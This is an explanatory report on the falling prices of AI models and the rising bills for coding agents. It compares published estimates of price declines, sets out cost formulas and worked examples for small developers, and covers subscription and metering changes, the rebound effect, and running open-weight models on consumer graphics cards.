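| Source | Price measured | Period | Fall per year | Time to fall 55-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cheapest cost per task, one level of the index | Feb to Aug 2026 | 56-fold in under six months | Under 6 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost of a score, five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 19 months |
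| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a score among best-value models, three benchmarks | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 21 to 30 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token price at constant capability, weighted by use | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | 3.4-fold | 3.2 years |
| Du | List price in the economy band | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold | 6.4 years |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability, unweighted | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 7.9 years |
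| Zhang and colleagues | List price of the same model | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | 1.2-fold | 27 years |

For a developer who is willing to switch models, the relevant rows are those for the cheapest way to reach a score, and five- to 13-fold a year looks like the best-supported range. But Gundlach and colleagues took their scores and token counts from Epoch, so the two results are not fully independent. Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, which should resemble Epoch's measure, and found that its price fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Part of the gap may be that a price per token misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to check this with a price per completed task, but the only token counts available date from the summer of 2026 and cover 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest. The resulting intervals include both a rise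 and a fall.

### Why the price falls

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of falling prices by comparing two groups of models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so any company with suitable chips can run the models and sell access to them. Companies that host the same open-weight model sell the same thing, so they can charge little above cost. Falls in their prices should mostly reflect lower costs.

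For open-weight models, the cost of achieving a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Chips got about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of just over three to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model design. When closed models are included, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. They interpret the additional declines, 1.2-fold and 2.5-fold respectively, as competition cutting into sellers' margins.

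One of the design changes is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the numbers in its weights) for each token. Du notes that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold. Du also attributes the decline to software and none of it to hardware. This split is less informative than it looks, because Du counts as software everything that the hardware data don't explain.

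The effect of competition is clearer in particular episodes. Du's data show a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14. Early in 2025, DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that most of o1's price came from market power, which seems right, although R1 was not an exact substitute.

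### Whether investors are paying for the fall

The prices may be artificially low, because AI companies have raised enormous sums and many of them lose money. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

A subsidy can keep lowering a price only if the subsidy keeps growing. If a task always cost $1 to run and its price fell 13-fold a year from there, investors would be covering 92 cents of the cost after one year and 99.4 cents after two. A company that went from breaking even to covering half the cost of every task would halve its price only once. Subsidies could explain a roughly twofold drop somewhere in these series, but hardly a 13-fold fall every year.

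The open-weight comparison gives more direct evidence about subsidies. A host that sells below cost probably can't recover the loss later, because its customers can move to another host of the identical model. On GPQA Diamond, the open-weight price fell nearly as fast as the overall price, so subsidies could explain little of the decline. They could explain more of it on AIME. The comparison depends on choosing the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval included no fall.

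Hosts' prices also seem to cover the cost of their chips. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) estimated the cost of serving a model from a chip's speed, its memory and the delays between chips, assuming each Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour. The host Fireworks charged $0.20 per million tokens for the smaller version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and $0.90 for the larger one. Erdil estimated that hosts' markups over chip rental were positive but less than twofold. He calls this version of the calculation crude, and it covers only small models from 2024. The rental price could also be too low if investors have overbuilt data centres.

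Hosts don't pay for training, which Meta funded in Llama's case. If that funding runs out, a shop that relies on an open-weight model is still fairly safe, because the published weights remain available and hosts can keep selling access to the model for the cost of the chips. The supply of better and cheaper models would be at risk, though. Outsiders can't check the costs of closed models this way, and the two promotional prices that later rose show that some launch prices are temporary.

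### Test questions and finished jobs

If benchmark questions leak into the data that companies train on, newer models score above their real ability, and the price of a given level of ability appears to fall faster than it does. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability score and found that six behaved differently for models of different years, a pattern consistent with leakage. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models. But the estimated price decline shrank from 59% a year to 32% under one of Zhu's three statistical treatments, and from 40% to 29% under the most cautious one, though the latter difference could be chance. Epoch's rate could be biased in the same way, by an unknown amount.

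Even an uncontaminated test measures only part of a job. Mira, a reader commenting on the same article, distinguished the price of thinking from the price of work someone can rely on, which includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off. Mira expected the price of reliable work to fall much more slowly, and the shop's figures support this. With review, missed errors and upkeep included, the 55-fold fall in the model's price lowers the cost of a finished reply only from about $1.85 to about $0.66.

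A fixed score may also be too low for the job. The $0.0004 answer on GPQA Diamond comes from a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong. A developer whose customers will accept only one error in 50 has to pay for a more accurate model, if one exists. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it sets for employees. The price of doing such tasks to that standard is therefore still the price of hiring a person.

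Developers can find the price of their own task by collecting about 50 past cases with known good answers and testing models on them, starting with the cheapest that might work and moving up in price until one passes. Once they have the cases, they can easily repeat the test whenever a new low-priced model appears and see how far the price of that task has fallen, which published rates can't show.

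## Why developers' bills can rise while prices fall

The price of a fixed task has been falling several-fold a year, but the average bill for a coding agent has risen. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, with daily costs below $12 for 90% of users. By August 2026, Anthropic's figures were about $13 per developer per active day on average and below $30 for 90% of users. Its monthly estimate rose faster, from $50–60 per developer to $150–250.

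Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones suggests that developers used Claude Code on about nine days a month in 2025 and on 12 to 19 days in 2026. They also seem to have spent more on each of those days. The comparison is rough, because the later figures cover "enterprise deployments" and the earlier monthly figure assumes the use of Claude Sonnet 4. Both sets of figures describe customers who pay by the token, so they are a poor guide to what subscribers pay.

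The average is also a poor guide to any one person's bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* follows 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th.

Firms are also spending more on AI of all kinds. They spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 per employee in 2026, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank.

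### Tasks, tokens and price

A developer's bill is the product of three numbers:

spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token halves while a developer does one and a half times as many tasks and each task takes twice as many tokens, the bill rises by 50%. For many users of coding agents, the number of tasks and the tokens used per task have together grown faster than the price has fallen.

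The number of tasks rises because starting one takes little effort. A developer can type a request, leave the agent running and start another task. *Claude Code Usage Limits* (Dubey, 2026) describes a small web agency that runs several agents at once across more than a hundred code repositories. The agents share one subscription allowance, and the agency had to plan its day around not running out. Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when its members plan before they work, since each keeps its own copy of the conversation.

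Tokens per task rise as the jobs get longer, and faster than the jobs do. If each step adds a tokens to the conversation and the agent re-reads everything before it at every step, then after n steps it has re-read

a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens a step, that comes to 2.45 million after 50 steps and 9.9 million after 100. Doubling the length of the session quadruples the re-reading. At Claude Opus 5.5's price for cached text, the re-reading costs $0.49 in the shorter session and $1.98 in the longer one, so splitting the work into two separate sessions would save about a dollar.

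Some of the re-reading is wasted. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive models took more file actions, and about half of these repeated an action on a file the agent had already opened or changed. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that early runs of SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, averaged 27.2 million tokens. The engineer whose ten weeks with Claude Code gave the earlier $518 estimate used about 1.3 million tokens per request.

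The price developers pay per token would fall if they stayed with the same level of model, but many switch to better ones. At JetBrains, a new top model arrived in the fourth week of the study and accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks. Customers of the marketplace OpenRouter also used lower prices to buy better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a journal article which found that the median capability score of the models in use there, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

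Using more tokens doesn't produce proportionally more work. JetBrains engineers made only about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Part of the gap is work that commits don't include, such as research and planning. Engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens. The same study cites a company that ordered its engineers to double the number of changes they merged. They did, and the company's spending on AI rose at least 20-fold.

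### A $10,000 week

Pike and his co-founder had spent a year handing more of their programming to agents. By April 2026 the agents were fixing style errors, updating old libraries and resolving conflicts between changes without being asked. The co-founder was shipping 30 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in a day, and the company could answer users' requests the same day. Then Pike added up the bills and found they were spending $10,000 a week. He compared this with another company's advice to spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day, about 77 times Anthropic's average.

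Much of the money went to agents running on rented machines in the cloud. A developer can start many of these at once and easily miss that one is doing something useless. Pike's start-up used agents from Cursor, which charged more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rates. Cursor also instructed the agents to keep going and to upload unfinished work. They uploaded it about ten times as often as sessions that a person was steering, and each upload set off another round of automated tests and AI checks.

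Pike and his co-founder cut the spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of their speed, though he gives no figure for the new bill. They reduced the uploads and stopped the agents from reading the full output of every test run, because the agents needed only the word "success". Pike also recommends letting agents sit idle while people work out what to build.

His account describes one well-funded start-up, and few small developers could run up such a bill. But it does show how all three factors can rise together, with more tasks, more tokens in each, and a marked-up price. Each automation looked sensible by itself because it replaced work that somebody had been doing by hand.

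### From flat fees to meters

A flat subscription works well for the provider when customers use similar amounts. A person chatting with a model can type only so fast, which limits the cost of serving them, but an agent can run all night. Suppose a provider has 100 subscribers paying $20 a month. Ninety mostly chat and cost $5 each to serve, while ten run agents and cost $200 each. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $2,450, although it makes money on 90 of its 100 subscribers. Raising the fee for everyone would first drive away the people who mostly chat, so the remaining subscribers would cost more to serve on average.

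Outsiders can't tell how much providers lose on flat plans, because they see list prices but not costs. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud bills, puts a serious agent session at $5 to $15 at metered rates. One session a day for 22 working days would cost $110 to $330, while the larger of Anthropic's Max plans cost $200 a month in mid-2026. If a subscriber uses $330 of tokens on that plan, the provider loses money only if serving those tokens costs it more than $200. Arize, another software vendor, argues that AI companies lose money on agent users with flat plans but earn a good margin on metered sales.

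GitHub (2026), which sells the coding assistant Copilot, wrote that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. It said that it had absorbed much of the difference in cost and that the arrangement was "no longer sustainable".

On 1 June 2026 GitHub replaced Copilot's monthly count of requests with credits that users spend at each model's metered rate. Plan prices stayed the same, and Pro ($10 a month), Pro+ ($39) and Business ($19 per user) each came with credits equal to its price. Simple code completion remained free. Before the change, a subscriber who ran out of requests could carry on with a cheaper model. According to GitHub, work now stops when the credits run out unless the subscriber has set a budget for extra use.

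At Opus 5.5's list price, $10 of credits covers about 14 of the sample tasks from the first section. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), from a site that compares AI subscriptions, collects complaints posted online in September and October by subscribers who were used to more. One Copilot user reported that two requests to a new model at its highest setting had used up the month's allowance and almost $8 more. A customer on Cursor's $200 plan wrote that one small task with Opus 5.5 had used about 21% of the monthly quota. These are probably extreme cases, since people post when they are angry, but they fit the wide variation in tokens per task.

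In June 2025, Cursor changed the limit on its $20 plan from a number of requests to an amount of model use, and that August Anthropic added weekly limits alongside its five-hour ones. In December 2026, OpenAI began combining the ChatGPT and Codex allowances and measuring them in tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the company expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. Keverenge (2026) notes in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI has not disclosed how large the new limits are.

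A usage limit of unknown size can shrink while list prices stay the same. In November 2026 OpenAI emailed Codex users that it had been counting too little usage for some requests to two of its newest models. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that users now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that the email gave no figures. The correction therefore raised the price of their usage by an unknown amount.

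### When cheaper use means more spending

When a price falls, people often buy more, and sometimes so much more that they spend more in total. Economists call this the rebound effect, and its extreme form the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If the elasticity ε stays constant, then

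new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε)

When ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so spending rises when the price falls. The table starts with a developer who buys 50 tasks a month at $1 each.

| Elasticity | Tasks if price halves | Bill | Tasks if price falls tenfold | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | $35 | 158 | $16 |
| 1 | 100 | $50 | 500 | $50 |
| 1.1 | 107 | $54 | 629 | $63 |
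| 1.5 | 141 | $71 | 1,581 | $158 |

The evidence suggests that the price elasticity of demand is somewhere near 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's data to make a preliminary short-run estimate of just above 1, and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall. It also reports that total use of some very cheap, efficient models rose sharply as their prices fell, because people used longer contexts and ran more repeats.

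OpenRouter is a vendor with an interest in high usage, and estimates like these can be too high or too low. A customer who switches from a rival to a newly cheap model adds to that model's sales without buying more AI, which makes demand look more elastic. A short-run estimate can make demand look less elastic, because it misses the programs that people will think of only after a year of lower prices.

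The developer's time limits the rebound, because somebody has to describe each task and check the result. At five minutes each, the 1,581 tasks in the last row would take 132 hours a month, close to a full-time job. Spending can grow beyond that limit when agents generate tasks and check each other's work, as they did at Pike's start-up.

### What an hour of agent work costs

The price series in the previous section track a fixed level of performance, but developers keep giving agents longer jobs. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked in December 2025 whether those jobs were becoming more expensive compared with human work. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI. He started from the time horizons that METR, a group that tests AI models, publishes for each model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes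 a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Ord defined the hourly cost of an agent as

hourly cost = cost of a task at the time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon

If the length of the tasks agents can complete and the cost of running agents on those tasks both tripled each year, an hour's worth of work would still cost the same. If costs grew faster, the best agents would become less cost-competitive with people even as they took on longer tasks.

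METR published a chart of the time horizon each model reached at different levels of spending per task. Ord used it to find each model's lowest hourly cost, which ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total was therefore roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time.

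On the chart, models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, the horizons in METR's trend are growing faster than the horizons people can afford to use.

Ord's figures are probably too high. He notes that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from an older one, o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. Dividing the spending cap by the horizon also overstates the cost. METR's chart gives the horizon that a model reaches under a cap that applies to every task. Successes on tasks of four hours or more help to raise that horizon, and the cap has to be high enough to pay for them. A typical successful two-hour task therefore costs much less than the cap divided by a two-hour horizon would suggest.

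Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026, mainly to a companion essay in which Ord argued that newer training methods make models useful by having them write more, at a cost that recurs with every use. Denain accepted that a new ability can be expensive at first but doubted that it stays so. All the models on Ord's chart were among the best available when they came out, so the chart can't show how the cost of a given task changes later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

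Denain estimated very roughly that the cost of a given job falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. He had doubts about this estimate, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and because there may be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

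Ord's argument mostly applies to a developer who gives the newest agent the longest job it can manage, then a longer one when the next model arrives, while Denain's mostly applies to a developer whose jobs stay the same. Even if Ord's $240 for a two-hour task was right for GPT-5, the same task would cost $24 to $48 a year later at Denain's rate of decline. A small developer who can wait a year to automate the hardest tasks can avoid most of the cost Ord describes.

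### Staying within a fixed budget

A developer who spends $20 a month can count on getting more work for it each year only if the level of model and the size of the tasks stay roughly the same. At metered prices, $20 pays for 28 sample tasks on Opus 5.5, 14 on Claude Fable 5.2 and about 1,050 on GPT-6 Luna. With a subscription, the developer knows the bill in advance but not how much work it will cover. Metered use lets the developer decide how much work to do, but the bill is uncertain unless they set a cap.

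The largest saving usually comes from using a smaller model. Anthropic recommends its mid-priced Sonnet models for most coding and the more expensive Opus for hard design decisions. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* describes having a small model handle most of the work and call a larger one at key moments, such as before new code goes live. Pike warns that it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are easy, and that a weak model can take a long time on a hard one and produce something confidently wrong.

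How much a developer saves by trying a cheaper model first depends on how they detect its failures. Suppose GPT-6 Luna completes half of the sample tasks and Opus 5.5 completes all of them. Trying Luna first and passing its failures to Opus costs $0.38 a task in model fees, against $0.72 for using Opus alone. If automated tests catch the failures, the developer saves 47%. But if a person paid $20 an hour has to spend five minutes checking each attempt, starting with Luna costs $2.88 a task and starting with Opus costs $2.39.

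Keeping conversations short saves money without any loss of quality. Anthropic advises developers to clear the conversation between unrelated tasks, since even a one-line question at the end of a long session makes Claude Code re-read the whole history. A small script can pass the agent only the error lines from a 10,000-line log, which cuts tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds. Precise requests also help, because an agent asked to "improve this codebase" will read most of it. Asking for a summary of a long conversation saves less than it seems to, because the model must re-read the conversation to write the summary.

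Breaks can also be expensive. The provider's stored copy of the conversation lasts an hour for Claude subscribers and, by default, five minutes for developers who pay by the token. After that, they pay to process the whole conversation again with their next message. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens on an earlier Opus model, Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code* puts the cost at $0.05 a turn before the copy expires and $0.63 after. At Opus 5.5's prices, it is $0.02 before and $0.50 after. Subscribers who exceed their allowance and pay for extra use also get the five-minute limit unless they change a setting, so a coffee break can then cost them more.

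Developers can also reduce the cost of reasoning, which is billed as output. A single request can use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At Opus 5.5's price, 30,000 tokens cost $0.60, nearly as much as the whole sample task. Claude Code lets users choose a lower effort level for simple jobs.

A spending cap protects against the occasional very expensive run and probably loses little useful work. Bai and colleagues ranked four attempts at each problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more. An agent that has already used several times the normal amount for a task is more likely to be stuck than close to finishing, so it makes sense to stop it and restate the request.

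Both GitHub and Anthropic let customers limit spending beyond the monthly allowance, but the limit only helps if it is on the account being charged. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, warns that a metered API key left on a developer's computer can silently override their Claude subscription, so the developer pays by the token for work the monthly fee would have covered.

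## Jobs that run a model on every item

Bills for coding agents rise partly because developers keep giving the agents longer tasks. Jobs that handle one item at a time don't grow this way. An invoice is as long this year as it was last year, so when a developer moves invoice processing to a cheaper model, the bill falls by the full difference in price. These jobs include sorting messages, copying fields out of documents, searching archives, watching web pages for changes and checking every change to a program's code.

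### Reading 10,000 papers

CatalystNeuro, a small firm that builds software for neuroscience labs, wanted to know how often researchers reuse data from the DANDI Archive, a public collection of recordings from brains and nerve cells. The archive holds more than 400 datasets, according to *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*. About 10,000 papers might have used one of them, and the only way to find out was to read each paper.

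Ordinary software can list the candidates. CatalystNeuro's *find_reuse*, a program on GitHub, searches an index of biomedical papers for mentions of DANDI and other archives, downloads the text and picks out the dataset numbers. But a match shows only that a paper mentions a dataset. The researchers may have created the data themselves or cited it in passing, and a search for dataset numbers can't distinguish these cases from reuse.

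In August 2026, a model could read the 10,000 papers for a little over $100, or just over a cent each. In March, the same job would have cost several thousand dollars with an equally capable model, or 40 cents a paper if the total was $4,000. A year earlier, no model that good was on sale.

That August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could read a 40,000-token paper and write 1,600 tokens for one cent. The same paper would have cost about five cents three weeks before CatalystNeuro published its figures. OpenAI had since cut Luna's price by roughly 80%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. Developers already using Luna got this saving without switching models.

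The price per paper decided whether the firm could read all the papers or only a sample. At 40 cents each, $200 covers 500 papers. That is enough to estimate the overall share that reuse data, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way if the true share is 20%. It is too few to show which datasets researchers reuse, because 500 papers spread over 400 datasets is about one per dataset, compared with about 25 in the full set. A cheap pass is also easier to repeat, since a badly worded question wastes $100 instead of $4,000.

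A person taking five minutes a paper would need 833 hours, which would cost about $16,700 at $20 an hour. The model already cost about a quarter of that in March, and the full job still wasn't worth doing. Nobody was going to pay $16,700 for the answer, so the cost of a person is the wrong comparison here. In the email example, an item is worth the staff time the automation replaces. For work that nobody was doing, the value is what the answer is worth, which for this firm was evidently more than $100 and less than several thousand dollars.

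Research funders have the same question about the data they pay for. DataSeer, a company that tracks data sharing, built a similar system with the Michael J. Fox Foundation and tried it on 6,000 articles the foundation had funded, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

### What one item has to be worth

The shop's break-even rule, solved for the model's cost, gives the most a job can afford to pay the model per item:

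highest viable model cost = V − r − e × L − (B ÷ T + U) ÷ N

The table applies this to six jobs. All the volumes, values and token counts are assumptions that seem plausible for a small firm. Every job except the archive search costs $400 to build, which the firm wants to recover within a year, and $40 a month to maintain. Staff time costs $20 an hour unless stated otherwise.

- **Code checks:** 200 changes a month. One check in 20 catches a bug that would have taken a developer two hours to fix later, at $40 an hour. Reading the model's comments takes the developer a minute. The model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000.
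- **Email replies:** the shop's 400 emails, with 5,000 tokens read and 500 written.
- **Invoices:** 500 a month, each replacing two minutes of typing and taking 20 seconds to check. One in 100 goes through with an error that costs $10. The model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300.
- **Archive search:** 10,000 papers, read once, for an answer worth $1,000 in total. Someone checks 200 of the model's judgements by hand, at five minutes each. The build costs $400 and there is no upkeep. The model reads 15,000 tokens and writes 300.
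- **Message sorting:** 5,000 a month, each replacing a five-second glance. Nobody checks the labels, and one in 100 is wrong at a cost of 50 cents. The model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 20.
- **Page watching:** 50 web pages every hour, or 36,000 checks a month. One check in 1,000 finds a change worth $5 and another raises a false alarm, and each alert takes a minute to read. The model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 100.

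| Job | Worth of one item (assumed) | Other costs per item (assumed) | Viable if the model costs less than | Cost on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cost on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | $4.00 | $1.03 | $2.97 | 0.25¢ | 10¢ |
| Email replies | $2.00 | $0.72 | $1.28 | 0.08¢ | 3¢ |
| Invoices | $0.67 | $0.36 | $0.31 | 0.05¢ | 1.8¢ |
| Archive search | 10¢ | 7.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 0.17¢ | 6.6¢ |
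| Message sorting | 2.8¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.8¢ | 0.01¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Page watching | 0.5¢ | 0.27¢ | 0.23¢ | 0.03¢ | 1.2¢ |

Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as classification and extraction, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. For code checks, emails and invoices, even Opus 5.5 costs far less than the limit, so a developer should choose whichever model makes the fewest mistakes. Cheap models matter for the archive search and page watching, where Opus costs too much. Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so a page check would have cost 0.3 cents and page watching would have lost money.

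Even with a free model, sorting saves less than it costs to build and maintain below about 3,200 messages a month. Code checks lose money if they run too often, for instance on every unfinished upload, as at Pike's start-up. If the team ran 2,000 checks instead of 200 and caught the same bugs, each check would be worth 40 cents, but reading its result would still cost 67 cents of a developer's time. Running the check once, when the change is finished, makes more sense.

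Extra charges can also cost more than the tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so a page watcher that searches for each page costs a cent per check in search fees, more than four times the limit in the table. Fetching a page at a known address costs nothing beyond its tokens. A few lines of ordinary code can reduce the cost further by comparing each page with its last saved copy and calling the model only when the text has changed.

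### Small tasks at a fixed price

Experimental economists often pay volunteers to do dull tasks, such as adding numbers or copying out distorted text, to measure how much effort people put in. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) asked whether online volunteers could profitably hand these tasks to an AI model. Because the tasks are short and paid by the piece, the study also tests whether running a model on single items is worth the price.

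The researchers ran each of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 times on each of eight standard tasks. The model received the instructions and a picture of the task, as if a volunteer had sent it a screenshot. Only an exactly correct answer counted. An attempt also failed if it took more than two minutes or used more than 2,048 tokens, including reasoning.

The table shows published costs divided by 20, because they cover all 20 runs of a task. The costs for GPT-5.4 and for picking the best model are the pay for correct answers minus the study's net gains.

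| Choice of model | Correct answers | Model cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for each task | 93.1% | about 0.7¢ |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | about 1.0¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | under 1.25¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | over 80% | under 2¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% | 0.15¢ |
| Cheapest models | about 60% | under 0.25¢ |

At 25 cents per correct answer, which Belotti and colleagues call a conservative rate for online experiments, every model made a profit. GPT-5.4 earned the most of any single model, $3.92 per 20 answers. Flash Lite earned about $3.87, with a seventh of the model cost, and would earn more than GPT-5.4 if the rate fell below about 19 cents. But a wrong answer cost the volunteer only the missing 25 cents. In a business that also has to fix mistakes, GPT-5.4 could be the more profitable model even at a rate below 19 cents.

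Accuracy varied far more by task than these averages suggest. All 23 models added three numbers correctly every time, and they averaged at least 90% on decoding letters from a table, completing number sequences and finding two numbers that sum to ten. They averaged 77% on distorted text, 37% on copying a string of symbols, 27% on counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits and 25% on a small Sudoku. The token limit probably lowered the Sudoku scores, because the puzzles take a lot of working out. Telling the models they would earn money for correct answers made no difference.

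Using the best model for each task raised accuracy from 82.5% to 93.1% and cost less than using GPT-5.4 for everything. According to Belotti and colleagues, this would earn $4.51 per 20 answers. The gain is somewhat overstated, because they chose the best of 23 models and scored it on the same 20 runs. A model that gets 15 of 20 right with some luck may have a true rate nearer 60%. A developer who picks a model this way should retest the winner on new items. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are likely to do better. Gemini Pro gained 22 percentage points between versions 2.5 and 3.1.

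### Keeping the cost per item down

The simplest choice is a cheap hosted model, because there is nothing to install and the bill for a quiet month is close to zero. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same rates, but MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Haiku cost $0.41 per benchmark task at maximum effort and Luna $0.15. Haiku wrote about three times as many tokens but scored higher, 36 against 28. For sorting messages, where the answer is one word, a developer can usually turn the effort down and avoid most of that expense.

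The format of the input can affect the cost more than the choice of model. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for any request over 100,000 tokens, so reading 10,000 such files would cost $625. Reading 15,000 tokens of plain text from each paper would cost $15 in total. Extracting the text first is worth an afternoon of programming, although it may lose tables and figures that the answer depends on.

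OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch processing of requests that can wait. Batch processing suits an archive search or a night's invoices, but not a customer waiting for a reply. It suits a program that watches a web page for changes only if no one would act on a change before the next morning.

Routing sends only the hard items to an expensive model, as in the cascades that Zellinger and Thomson tested. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most of what an agent asks of a model is narrow and repetitive, so developers should use small models by default and large ones sparingly. It puts the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost for one with 70 to 175 billion. With h as the share of items sent on to the large model, the cost per item is

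small model's cost + h × large model's cost

At the table's figures, reading the 10,000 papers costs about $17 on Haiku 5.5 and $660 on Opus 5.5. Reading them all with Haiku and passing one in ten to Opus costs about $83, or $41 in a batch.

The small model can output "unsure", but this misses errors it makes with high confidence. Escalating every item on which two cheap models disagree catches some of these errors, and the second model costs only a hundredth of a cent per message. When the type of item predicts its difficulty, as it did in the economists' tasks, a fixed rule works better. For example, a developer can send typed invoices to the cheap model and handwritten ones to the expensive model, without relying on either to assess its own answers.

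### Running an open model at home

A developer can also download an open-weight model and run it on a gaming graphics card. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested this for small and medium-sized firms. On rented machines, they ran four open-weight models on three Nvidia cards, costing $500, $900 and $2,000, in 79 combinations of card, settings and workload. The workloads were short requests, questions about long documents, and a shared model with separate add-ons for different departments.

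To fit the models on the cards, they stored each weight with fewer digits. As a result, Qwen3-8B, the model they recommend starting with, scored about two percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense. Gemma3-12B scored about four points lower on the first two.

All three cards handled short requests well. With 128 requests at a time, the $2,000 card wrote about 6,900 tokens a second and the $500 card about 2,100, so the $500 card wrote more per dollar. The cards were much slower on long documents. With 8,000 tokens to read, the $2,000 card took less than half a second to start answering and the $500 card took nearly ten seconds. Doubling the length of the document roughly halved the speed.

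By their figures for documents of about 16,000 tokens, the $900 card could read 10,000 papers in about 15 hours, using roughly 40 cents of electricity at the American rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Haiku 5.5 would cost about $17 for the same job, so the card would pay for itself after about 56 such jobs. Qwen3-8B is also much worse at reading papers than the model that cost CatalystNeuro $100.

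The study calculates the break-even time in days as

price of the card ÷ (tokens per day × (provider's price per token − electricity per token))

| Card | 30 million tokens a day, against GPT-5 nano | Against GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 73 days | 15 days |
| $900 | 132 days | 27 days |
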